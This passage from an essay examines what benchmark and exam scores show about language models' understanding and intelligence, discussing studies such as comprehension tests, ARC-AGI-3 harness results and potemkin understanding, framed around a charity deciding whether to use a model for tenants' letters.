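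Yanai Elazar and colleagues looked for such cues in 2021. They altered the sentences until they made no sense, so that nobody could be expected to work out the answer, and gave them to a model called RoBERTa. Guessing would score 50%. In some tests, RoBERTa scored more than 80% on the original sentences and still got at least 60% on the altered ones. On those figures, stray associations could account for about a third of its advantage over guessing. The experiment doesn't show where the rest came from, and some of it might have been common sense.

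These results are now dated. RoBERTa came out in 2019, the same year that researchers released WinoGrande, a set of more than 43,000 similar sentences. They used a program to filter out sentences with giveaway associations. Kocijan and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that models had passed 90% on the original challenge by 2019, so the challenge can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Elazar thinks even a perfect score would show only skill at matching pronouns.

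His method is still useful. A charity that tests a model on multiple-choice questions about leases can delete the lease and ask the questions again. If the model still does well, its score comes partly from the wording of the options, and the charity should expect worse results on real letters, which have no options.

### Hard exams and easy sentences

Nobody checks whether a qualified solicitor can follow a simple sentence, because someone who couldn't would have failed the exams. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) checked whether language models can, putting 40 short questions to seven models and 400 people. One item states that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. Each model answered each question six times, three times with no length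 limit and three times with an instruction to use one word.

Taken together, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 scored highest, at 83%, while Falcon and Llama 2 each got 66%. People got about 90%, and 51 of them made no mistakes. The models were also inconsistent. Even Falcon, the steadiest, gave three matching answers only 83% of the time. They also made some mistakes that people don't make. For example, when told that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, Google's Gemini replied that it couldn't be sure whether Franck was read to, partly because it had no details of John's reading material.

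In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) repeated the same questions with 120 people. Half could reread the sentences while answering, and they scored 85%. The rest scored 73%, below GPT-4's 81% on one-word answers. Goldberg and colleagues regard the version without rereading as the more natural test of comprehension, but it seems the less fair comparison because a model has the whole text available while it answers.

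Their complaint about the marking is stronger. In 40% of the questions, the verb described something people usually return, such as "kiss" or "hug". A reader who assumed that Mary was kissed back got no credit. Two coders re-marked the models' longer answers and judged that Dentella and colleagues had marked 25% of them ungenerously or wrongly. The critics also found that a later OpenAI model from the o1 series answered every question correctly.

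The weakness that Dentella and colleagues found was therefore smaller than they reported, and a newer model no longer had it on these questions. The result still matters for how people read exam scores. Before Dentella's team tested GPT-4, OpenAI had announced that the model passed a simulated bar exam, the American qualifying exam for lawyers, with a score around the top tenth of candidates. Anyone who trusted GPT-4 to tell who had deceived whom because of that score would have been wrong roughly one time in six. Success on the same questions in English doesn't guarantee success in other languages either. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026), which used translations of the questions by trained linguists, reports that models comprehended some languages better than others.

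Ananya reports that Nouha Dziri and colleagues found a similar reversal in 2024, when they asked GPT-4 and other models questions about AI-generated text and images and the models often got them wrong. Dziri considers this a paradox by human standards, since a person has to understand a subject before writing correctly about it. Other researchers have since built tests around such gaps. They call it a potemkin when a model correctly answers the defining questions about a concept and then misapplies it.

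### The same verdict on other grounds

People and models can also agree on an answer but reach it differently. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, had six models rate 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared these ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against published standards. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considers unreliable. The models agreed less often on the sites it considers reliable, and two of the six rated about a third of those unreliable.

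In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, who led the research, describes how language models and 50 people rated news sources and justified their ratings. Their verdicts were often similar. According to Quattrociocchi, people appealed to facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected which words tend to occur together. A summary from his university, Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, instead describes people as relying on rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria. If that description is more accurate, the people's grounds differed from the models' but were not obviously better.

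A model's explanation of its answer is poor evidence of how it reached that answer. Claude said it had carried the one when it had added by another method, and people also misreport their reasons. Loru and colleagues have better evidence from a test in which they gave models only a site's web address. They measured success with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a system's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Without the page, Gemini's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77, so most of their success evidently didn't depend on reading it.

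Judging a news outlet by its reputation isn't necessarily a fault, since a well-informed person can also rate a famous newspaper from its name, and Quattrociocchi himself lists an outlet's history among the things people consider. But it limits what the score supports, because reputation is no help with a site that opened last week and misleads when a respected site has new owners. The models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones, which a user who saw only the overall score would miss. Loru and colleagues suspect that the training data associate right-wing language with misinformation.

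Quattrociocchi draws a much broader conclusion, that a model cannot represent truth and can tell a reliable claim from an unreliable one only by analogy with earlier text. An experiment on ratings and justifications can't establish that. A more modest finding matters more in practice. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, reports that people often withheld judgement on news sources when the evidence was mixed, whereas models tended to give confident verdicts even when the question mentioned the uncertainty. A charity could work much more easily with a model that is sometimes wrong if the model hesitated when the evidence was uncertain.

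### Examinations written for people

Mitchell uses such findings to argue that we shouldn't interpret a model's score as we would a person's. She writes that a model can beat people on a benchmark called "reading comprehension" without being better than them at reading comprehension. The model may have trained on the test questions, or on others so similar that it can reuse their patterns, or it may have found a shortcut. Even if none of these is true, its score may not correlate with real-world performance the way a person's does.

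Professional examiners count on certain abilities going together in people. A candidate who can analyse a difficult lease on paper can usually also tell when a client has left something out, so the exam doesn't have to measure that. A model may have the first ability without the second, so somebody has to measure the second separately.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the case against GPT-4's exam results in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), within a week of the model's release. They suspected that GPT-4 had memorized some of the test material, so they tried it on problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. It regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published after 12 September, which was about when its training data ended. Such an abrupt drop is hard to explain by a change in the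 problems' difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor took the drop as a warning about GPT-4's other exam results, although it isn't direct evidence that bar exam questions were in the training data.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, which would be a problem even if GPT-4 had never seen the questions before. The exam gives a lot of weight to subject knowledge, where language models are strongest, and little to practical skills that are hard to test on paper. Critics make the same complaint about medical exams. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals using language models in their work instead. Neither objection is about whether a model understands, and a defender of scores can accept both, answering the first with new questions and the second with a test on the charity's own letters.

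Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, notes that people once assumed playing chess well took general intelligence, because it does in people, but machines then won at chess without being able to do much else. He finds signs of a similar mismatch between people and machines in GPQA, a set of science questions that specialists answer far better than other people do, even when the others can search the internet. Specialists scored twice as high as the others on the easier questions and four times as high on the hardest, but language models scored about the same on both. Fodor infers that the models were probably working differently from people, perhaps by using superficial rules.

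The first inference is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from it. Long multiplications are no harder than short ones for a pocket calculator, yet its method is general. The GPQA result does undermine the examiner's habit of treating success on hard questions as proof that the candidate can do the easy ones.

Fodor raises the same doubt about FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems whose designers said they required deep understanding and creative insight. He argues that the problems may require insight from people but not from models. A grader who checks only a final number can't tell whether a model used insight. A nearly perfect score would rule out lucky guessing, but it wouldn't by itself show what method the model used.

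### The argument from behaviour

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. Their main premise, quoted by Daily Nous, is that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". They say we judge by conversation and problem-solving instead, and that no single test is decisive but evidence accumulates. They argue that demanding more of machines is a double standard.

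Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes how they grade the evidence on three levels. The lowest requires adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which are rare even among people. In their view, the best models meet the first two levels. They add that intelligence needn't be perfect or work as ours does, which agrees with Millière and Rathkopf's criticism of mechanistic chauvinism.

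The breadth of this evidence counts against some of the shortcut explanations. A model can succeed on one set of photographs by detecting a ruler in them, but no known trick explains good results in law, mathematics, programming and conversation together. A critic has to suppose either many separate shortcuts or one procedure so widely useful that it seems odd to call it a shortcut.

Maudlin disputes the charge of a double standard. He argues that when we credit a stranger with intelligence, we already know that she has a human brain and grew up among people, and we are right to use that knowledge. A shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but she should stop trusting a glance if she learns that many people have been making convincing imitations. This argument is sound, and it agrees with the earlier calculation that a pass is weaker evidence when more candidates without the ability could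 have produced it. But the shopper can also cut the fruit open. Similarly, we can give a model tests on which the known shortcuts fail, and Maudlin's argument gives no reason to ignore the results.

Vannacci goes further in *AI and the human mind* (2026), a reply published in *Nature*. He writes that we have no explanation of human behaviour that leaves out intelligence, whereas a language model's known mechanism, statistical prediction of the next word, is enough to explain what it does. In his view, evidence of general intelligence would have to be behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. No system could meet that standard, because everything a system does comes from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail the test too. Bergen also denies that anyone has the explanation Vannacci relies on, since developers know how they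 trained the models but lack a detailed account of how the abilities arose.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who also replied in *Nature*, cite a 1964 experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also sort pictures they had never seen, but the three argue that nobody should credit the birds with abstract or flexible reasoning. The example is a good argument against hasty claims of intelligence but a weaker one against relying on a model, since someone who only needed such photographs sorted could have used the pigeons.

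This disagreement is partly about what "artificial general intelligence" means. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar environments, including pursuing goals without being prompted. Chen and his co-authors say a system that answers only when asked can still be intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, says the question itself is a bigger problem than their answer.

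Chen and his co-authors point out that people have false memories and state them confidently, so a model's hallucinations don't disqualify it from being intelligent. The charity could accept their whole argument and still not know whether to let the model draft replies to tenants. A tenant could lose her home because of an invented deadline, so the charity would need to know how often the model invents one.

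## The view that each inference from a score needs its own support

A third group of writers thinks nobody should expect one score to settle both whether a model is intelligent and whether it should draft a charity's letters. They borrow their approach from educational and psychological testing. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, holds that people validate a proposed interpretation or use of the scores, not the test itself. The American professional standards for testing, as Shepard (2016) reports in *Evaluating test validity*, likewise define validity as how far evidence and theory support reading the scores in a certain way for a certain purpose. The standards' chapter *Validity* gives the example of a conscientiousness test that a counsellor, an employer or a researcher could use, and the purpose affects what the scores have to mean. Similarly, a bar exam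 can be a good basis for licensing law graduates but a poor one for choosing software.

### Conditions for each step

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's method to benchmarks. A researcher first states the conclusion she wants to draw, then lists the conditions under which it would follow from the score. She looks for evidence for and against each condition, and cuts the conclusion back to what the evidence supports. The four inferences that the charity might draw have these conditions:

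| Inference | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Generalization | The test items are independent of the model, come at random from one source, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | Scores stay similar on related tasks and data, and one grading rule is informative about others |
| Conceptualization | The tasks capture the essentials of the ability, the items cover its range, and the grading rule reflects success at it |
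| Decision | Acting on the score serves the goal, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful effects on the wider system |

Kane compares the steps in an argument to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the conclusion can fail too, however sound the other steps are. A long argument is risky even when every step looks good. If four steps each have an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only about 66%.

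Freiesleben and Zezulka try the method on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to measure progress in image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues gathered new photographs in the same way and retested well-known models. The models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Models also got five guesses per picture, so one could get full marks for a miniature schnauzer even if its other four guesses were a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence about which of two models is better at classifying images, but poor evidence about how often either is right. The charity would need both kinds of evidence, because the better of two models may still make too many mistakes to be useful.

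The method also shows where defenders and critics of scores are arguing about different inferences. Defenders who test a model on the charity's own letters need to support only generalization and the decision step, and Searle disputes neither. Freiesleben and Zezulka also distinguish interpretation from use. A sound interpretation doesn't by itself justify a use, and a good reason not to use a model in some setting doesn't necessarily cast doubt on what its score means.

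### Three accounts of construct validity

Claims about reasoning or understanding are the hardest to support, because nobody can observe these abilities directly. Psychologists call such abilities constructs. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what it takes to measure a construct. The accounts give mechanism very different roles.

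Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the first of these accounts in 1955. They held that a construct, such as reasoning ability, gets its meaning from its place in a network of expected relations with other things. For instance, a leading theory of human abilities predicts that people who reason well will also have good working memory, while other work suggests that reasoning has little to do with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is then valid to the extent that its scores correlate as expected with scores for memory but not with scores for emotional intelligence. A researcher can check this without knowing how test-takers arrive at their answers.

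Under the inferential account of Samuel Messick and, later, Kane, researchers judge whether the evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score, including the consequences of acting on it. How a model works is one piece of evidence among several. Looking inside a model might show that it adds from a memorized table, but researchers could learn as much by testing it on longer numbers.

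Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended the causal account in 2004. They hold that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, much as changes in temperature make the mercury in a thermometer rise and fall. Validity therefore depends on how the scores are produced. Clever Hans's taps did not measure arithmetic ability, because his questioners' posture caused them. But the account doesn't require a human mechanism, so a test of clock arithmetic could be valid for Nanda's network even though the network did the arithmetic by rotation.

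Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models. He thinks the causal account is too demanding, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. He would still keep talking about models' abilities, because this helps people describe and predict what models do. He finds the inferential account too weak, because it gives researchers hardly any help in saying what reasoning is. Networks do help with this, and they are easier to build for models than for people, who get tired of taking tests.

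In practice, a researcher would choose a network and write a test for each narrow task in it, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. She would check that independently written tests of the same task agree, average the results into a reasoning score, and see whether that score correlates as expected with scores for other abilities across many models. Some studies suggest that language models can do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, contrary to what the human theory predicts. The tests, the theory, or both could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. He admits that a theory of human abilities may not fit models, but he would start from it because people who hear that a model "reasons" will understand the word in its human sense.

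A serious difficulty is that the expected correlations can have causes other than the ability. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores for reasoning and memory might rise together even if models earned both by shortcuts. Hans's admirers believed that he could spell and tell the time as well as add, and these apparent talents came and went together because they all depended on the same cues. Freiesleben replies to Borsboom that if an ability causes the scores, it will also produce correlations, so checking for them is at least necessary. That seems right, but it means that the absence of the expected correlations is stronger evidence against a test than their presence is in its favor. The most useful part of his proposal for the charity is that anyone who wants to pick a model for filling in tax forms by its reasoning score should first find out whether reasoning scores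 correlate with success at tax forms.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Few designers of benchmarks do this sort of work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 expert reviewers assessed the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. They found that:

- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely agreed definition;
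- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks;
- 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was easily available, and another 27.0% took some of them that way;
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results;
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers said it did.

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. The percentages are approximate, because agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that the team reviewed twice (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some that they advertise most.

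Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers: define the ability being tested, measure nothing else, choose representative items, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination (test questions or answers in a model's training data), use statistics, analyse the errors, and argue for the benchmark's validity. The flaws in convenient data can be easy to overlook. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score wouldn't predict how well it handles awkward numbers.

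Bean and colleagues apply their whole list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems designed to probe informal reasoning. A model can fail a problem by misreading it, reasoning badly or making an arithmetic mistake. Bean and colleagues would separate these failures, for example by rating how much each problem demands of each skill and by accepting an unevaluated sum as an answer. They also note that models did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of success at school mathematics questions, but that claims about logical reasoning need more argument.

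### One model, two scores

In September 2026 one model got two very different scores on the same games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games in which the player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach that goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that acquired knowledge would help little. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for official testing, and 55 private games for competitions.

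The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people who are new to the game, and thinking doesn't count as a move. The penalty is squared, so a model that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline on a level gets a quarter of the credit, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

A model also needs a harness, software that shows it each grid and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer built. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider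 Adapter.

The two scores support different claims. TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI greeted the release with "welcome to the AGI era". ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

| Claim | 62.7%, Standard harness | 99.9%, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
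| Astra would do about as well on more games like these, with the same harness | Yes, within a wide margin | Yes, with some room for failures |
| Astra is better at these games than a rival | Yes, if the rival used the same harness | Only as a comparison of each model with its developer's features |
| Astra learns these games in as few moves as people | No | Yes |
| Astra is AGI | No | No |
| Astra should answer tenants' letters | No | No |

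If we treat the 55 games as a random sample of what these designers would make, the margin of error on 62.7% is at most about 13 points either way. An average of 99.9% means Astra didn't fail any game outright. But a model that failed one new game in 20 would get through 55 without a failure about 6% of the time.

Many early reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW made the same comparison. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. The harness can affect a score more than reasoning effort does. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result under the Standard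 harness.

The higher figure is still legitimate. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed in July that Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history, as it does in OpenAI's products. Customers of those products should care more about the score with these settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are open to every customer but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. He has good reason to rule them out, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

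The claim about human efficiency holds only for moves. Under the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning effort beat the human baseline, which is the median for people who finished the level, on 96.0% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each they completed.

The games may not have been new to Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers have trained models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles resembling its earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it. Astra's scores can't rule out similar practice on games. Such practice wouldn't undermine a prediction about more games from the same designers, but it would weaken any claim about unfamiliar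 situations.

ARC Prize read the notes Astra kept while playing and found that they recorded the positions of objects, the rules and its plans in a compact code. Under the Standard harness, Astra relied on these notes from one move to the next, so they are better evidence of how it played than an explanation given afterwards would be. They suggest that it did work out the rules. Under the Provider Adapter, part of the reasoning is hidden, so there is less of this evidence for the higher score. Neither score is enough to conclude that Astra is AGI because, as ARC Prize says, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

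### How much evidence is enough

An obvious objection is that this view only postpones the dispute. Somebody still has to say how much evidence each inference needs, and people who disagreed about whether a model understands will disagree about that too. Freiesleben and Zezulka concede that validity is a matter of degree, and their procedure doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

For decisions, defenders of this view have a good answer, which is that the consequences of a mistake should set the standard. The charity's threshold already rises with the harm a wrong letter does. A games studio that wants Astra to try out new puzzles might reasonably act on the 99.9% right away, because a failure would waste only an afternoon. Somebody has to judge how bad it is for a tenant to lose her home, and no test can do that. But a sceptic and an enthusiast can agree on a threshold even if they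 disagree about Searle's argument.

Comparing harm with good works less well for deciding when claims about reasoning or general intelligence have enough support. When no particular decision depends on the claim, the comparison can't settle how much support is enough, and a critic can always ask for one more condition. The third view may well leave the dispute over such claims permanently unresolved.

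This view is also open to abuse, because whoever lists the conditions can choose easy ones. A seller could list five that the product meets and leave out a sixth that it fails. The charity can partly protect itself by writing its own list before it sees any scores and asking someone with no stake in the result to look for the weakest step.

Extrapolation will often be that step. It requires similar results on "related" tasks, and the charity can't test them all. The charity has to guess which changes to a letter could cause the model to make mistakes, and the natural way to do that is to ask what would confuse a person.

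## Whether models fail where people expect them to

Examiners also choose questions on the points that weak candidates usually get wrong, because a three-hour exam cannot cover all of tenancy law. A student who counts every notice period from the wrong day will make that mistake whenever the day matters, so one good question will expose it. Short exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. If language models misunderstand things in other ways, a model could answer every exam question correctly and then make a mistake on a letter that no examiner would have thought difficult.

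### Keystone sets

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put this idea into mathematical form. They take a concept, such as the haiku, and the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all pieces of text relevant to it, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$, which gives 1 to the texts it counts as valid and 0 to the others. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The interpretations that people might hold form a set $\mathcal{F}_h$, and every member of it except $f^*$ is a human misunderstanding. A keystone set is a minimal set of texts $S$ such that

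$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

In other words, only a person who understands the concept would get every question in the keystone set right.

Suppose people understand haikus in just three ways, one correct and two mistaken, and an examiner has three poems to choose from. The table shows which poems count as haikus under each interpretation.

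| Interpretation | Poem A (5, 7 and 5 syllables) | Poem B (5, 8 and 5) | Poem C (3, 4 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Yes | No | No |
| Mistaken: lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | Yes | No |
| Mistaken: any poem of three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A language model's | Yes | No | Yes |

Poem B is a keystone set by itself, because both kinds of mistaken person accept it. The examiner can ask about only that poem and pass everyone who rejects it. The model passes by rejecting poem B, but it also accepts poem C, which no person who rejected poem B would do. Mancoridis and her colleagues call such an error a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

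Keystones are a valid test of language models when the set of interpretations a model might have, $\mathcal{F}_l$, is the same as the set a person might have, $\mathcal{F}_h$. A single model with potemkin understanding is enough to show that keystones are not a valid test.

The condition $\mathcal{F}_l=\mathcal{F}_h$ is sufficient but stronger than necessary, because strange mistakes undermine an exam only if it fails to detect them. A model could misunderstand haikus in a way no person ever has, and the exam would still work as long as poem B revealed the misunderstanding. The definition also requires an interpretation to be right about every text in $\mathcal{X}$, so someone who understands haikus but miscounts a syllable once has the wrong interpretation. The formalism doesn't separate slips from misunderstandings, as the distinction between performance and competence is meant to do.

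Mancoridis and colleagues accept the hold-out principle for further exam questions. Their doubts concern other tasks, which they think users usually care about more.

### Defining a concept and using it

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" looked for potemkins, cases where a model appears to understand a concept but does not. It started with definitions, since we normally assume that someone who can define a haiku knows what one is. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were asked to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Each model then did three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly.

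| Task | What the model had to do | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate is the proportion of wrong answers, except in classification, where the researchers doubled it. Random guessing would get half the yes-or-no questions wrong, so a doubled rate of 1 means no better than chance. The other two rates needed no adjustment because they measure tasks, such as writing a sonnet, that a model can't do by guessing. The models made the fewest mistakes in classification, but a reader comparing the published rates could easily conclude that they made the most there.

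Some of the failures are hard to excuse. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme. But the average also includes much harder tasks. One game theory task was to invent a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. An economics student who understood the idea could easily get that wrong at the first attempt. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task, while Claude 3.5 failed none of the generation tasks on psychological biases. Each of these results is based on about ten answers.

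The right answer wasn't always clear either. For the psychological biases, models had to identify whether people who asked on Reddit if they were overreacting showed a bias such as "naive cynicism". Three psychologists labelled each case, and the majority's label counted as correct. When they split two to one, an answer that matched the dissenting psychologist's label was marked wrong.

### Would people have passed?

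Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that the tasks were too hard and that people would fail them too. They responded with examples of model failures, chosen to illustrate mistakes that people typically wouldn't make. They didn't measure how often people who could define the concepts failed the same tasks.

The missing comparison with people matters more than it usually would, because whether a model has a potemkin depends on how people perform. Defining a concept is a keystone only if everyone who can define it can also use it. If a quarter of students who correctly define the sunk cost fallacy then fail to recognize it in a Reddit post, the definition is not a keystone, and a model that does the same has no potemkin.

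A critic on the forum LessWrong argues in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* that the assumption about people is obviously wrong, since students pass exams by memorizing definitions and standard types of problem. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* also concedes that academic exams don't always reflect what students can do. A good examiner therefore asks for more than a definition, and the fairest version of the argument would use that kind of exam as the keystone.

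The researchers simulated longer tests in which a model had to give the definition and answer several classification questions correctly, then checked whether it could get ten more right. The longer tests brought only modest gains. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that is right 95% of the time would succeed in only about 60% of attempts, and one that is right 72.5% of the time, the average for classification, in about 4%. A model can fall well short of this standard and still be useful, or meet it by luck.

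### When a model marks its own work

Their other procedure needs no human graders. The researchers give a model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. When the model answers one correctly, they have it write five new questions on the same concept, answer them, and write a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then marks all these answers without being told where they came from. The researchers record a potemkin if it rejects an answer it had offered as correct or accepts one that was supposed to contain an error.

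In one case, the model correctly identified people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but later marked that answer wrong.

The overall rate was 0.62, which is also doubled, so the marks were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound because it misses cases where a model misunderstands something and wrongly accepts its own bad answer. But disagreements can have causes other than misunderstanding the concept. A model might make an arithmetic slip, reject a good answer for clumsy reasoning, or fail to spoil an answer and then correctly mark it as right. All of these raise the rate, so it could be too high as well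 as too low.

They also ran a simpler check, in which a model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later had to say which it was. They called it incoherence when the model's answer didn't match what it had set out to write, and they doubled the error rate as before. The doubled rate averaged 0.22, far below the 0.62 from the longer procedure, and the models rank very differently on the two measures.

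| Model | Incoherence | Automated potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Claude 3.5 had the lowest potemkin rate of the nine models tested and nearly the highest incoherence. If both numbers measured how well a model grasps concepts, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. Freiesleben recommends this sort of check as part of a network account of validity, and the potemkin measures do badly on it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both trained to reason before answering, had low incoherence, which suggests that some incoherence comes from answering too quickly. The LessWrong critic, who otherwise dislikes the paper, considers incoherence the interesting measure and wants to know whether it falls as models get larger and reason for longer.

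### The gap in later models

All the models in that experiment date from 2024 or early 2025. Later studies have looked for similar gaps with different tests.

*KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on Korean questions that required the same knowledge but increasing skill in applying it. For three Korean models, failures of application rose from 37.3% of all failures at the lowest level to 76.9% at the highest. Given the necessary knowledge, seven of the eight models scored at least 83.3% at the middle level, but scores at the highest level still ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Models can therefore know a rule and fail to apply it. Students do this too, so a rise in difficulty alone doesn't show that the models failed in an unusual way.

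A similar gap appears in tests based on the one about Maxi and his chocolate. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares direct questions about a character's state of mind with questions that require a model to apply that knowledge. On one benchmark, SimpleToM, models did much worse on the second kind, but elsewhere the gap depended on the model and the task. Extra help in the prompt closed part of the gap, which suggests that the models already had some of the competence. Further training also helped.

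Newer models can also fail on the definitions themselves. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions of technical terms, some of which the researchers had falsified. In 78 cases Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both with reasoning switched on, accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning had rejected. Sometimes they silently filled in the missing part, and sometimes a model identified the problem in its written reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. A person who knows a term well can also read past a missing clause, but would be unlikely to approve the definition after noticing the gap.

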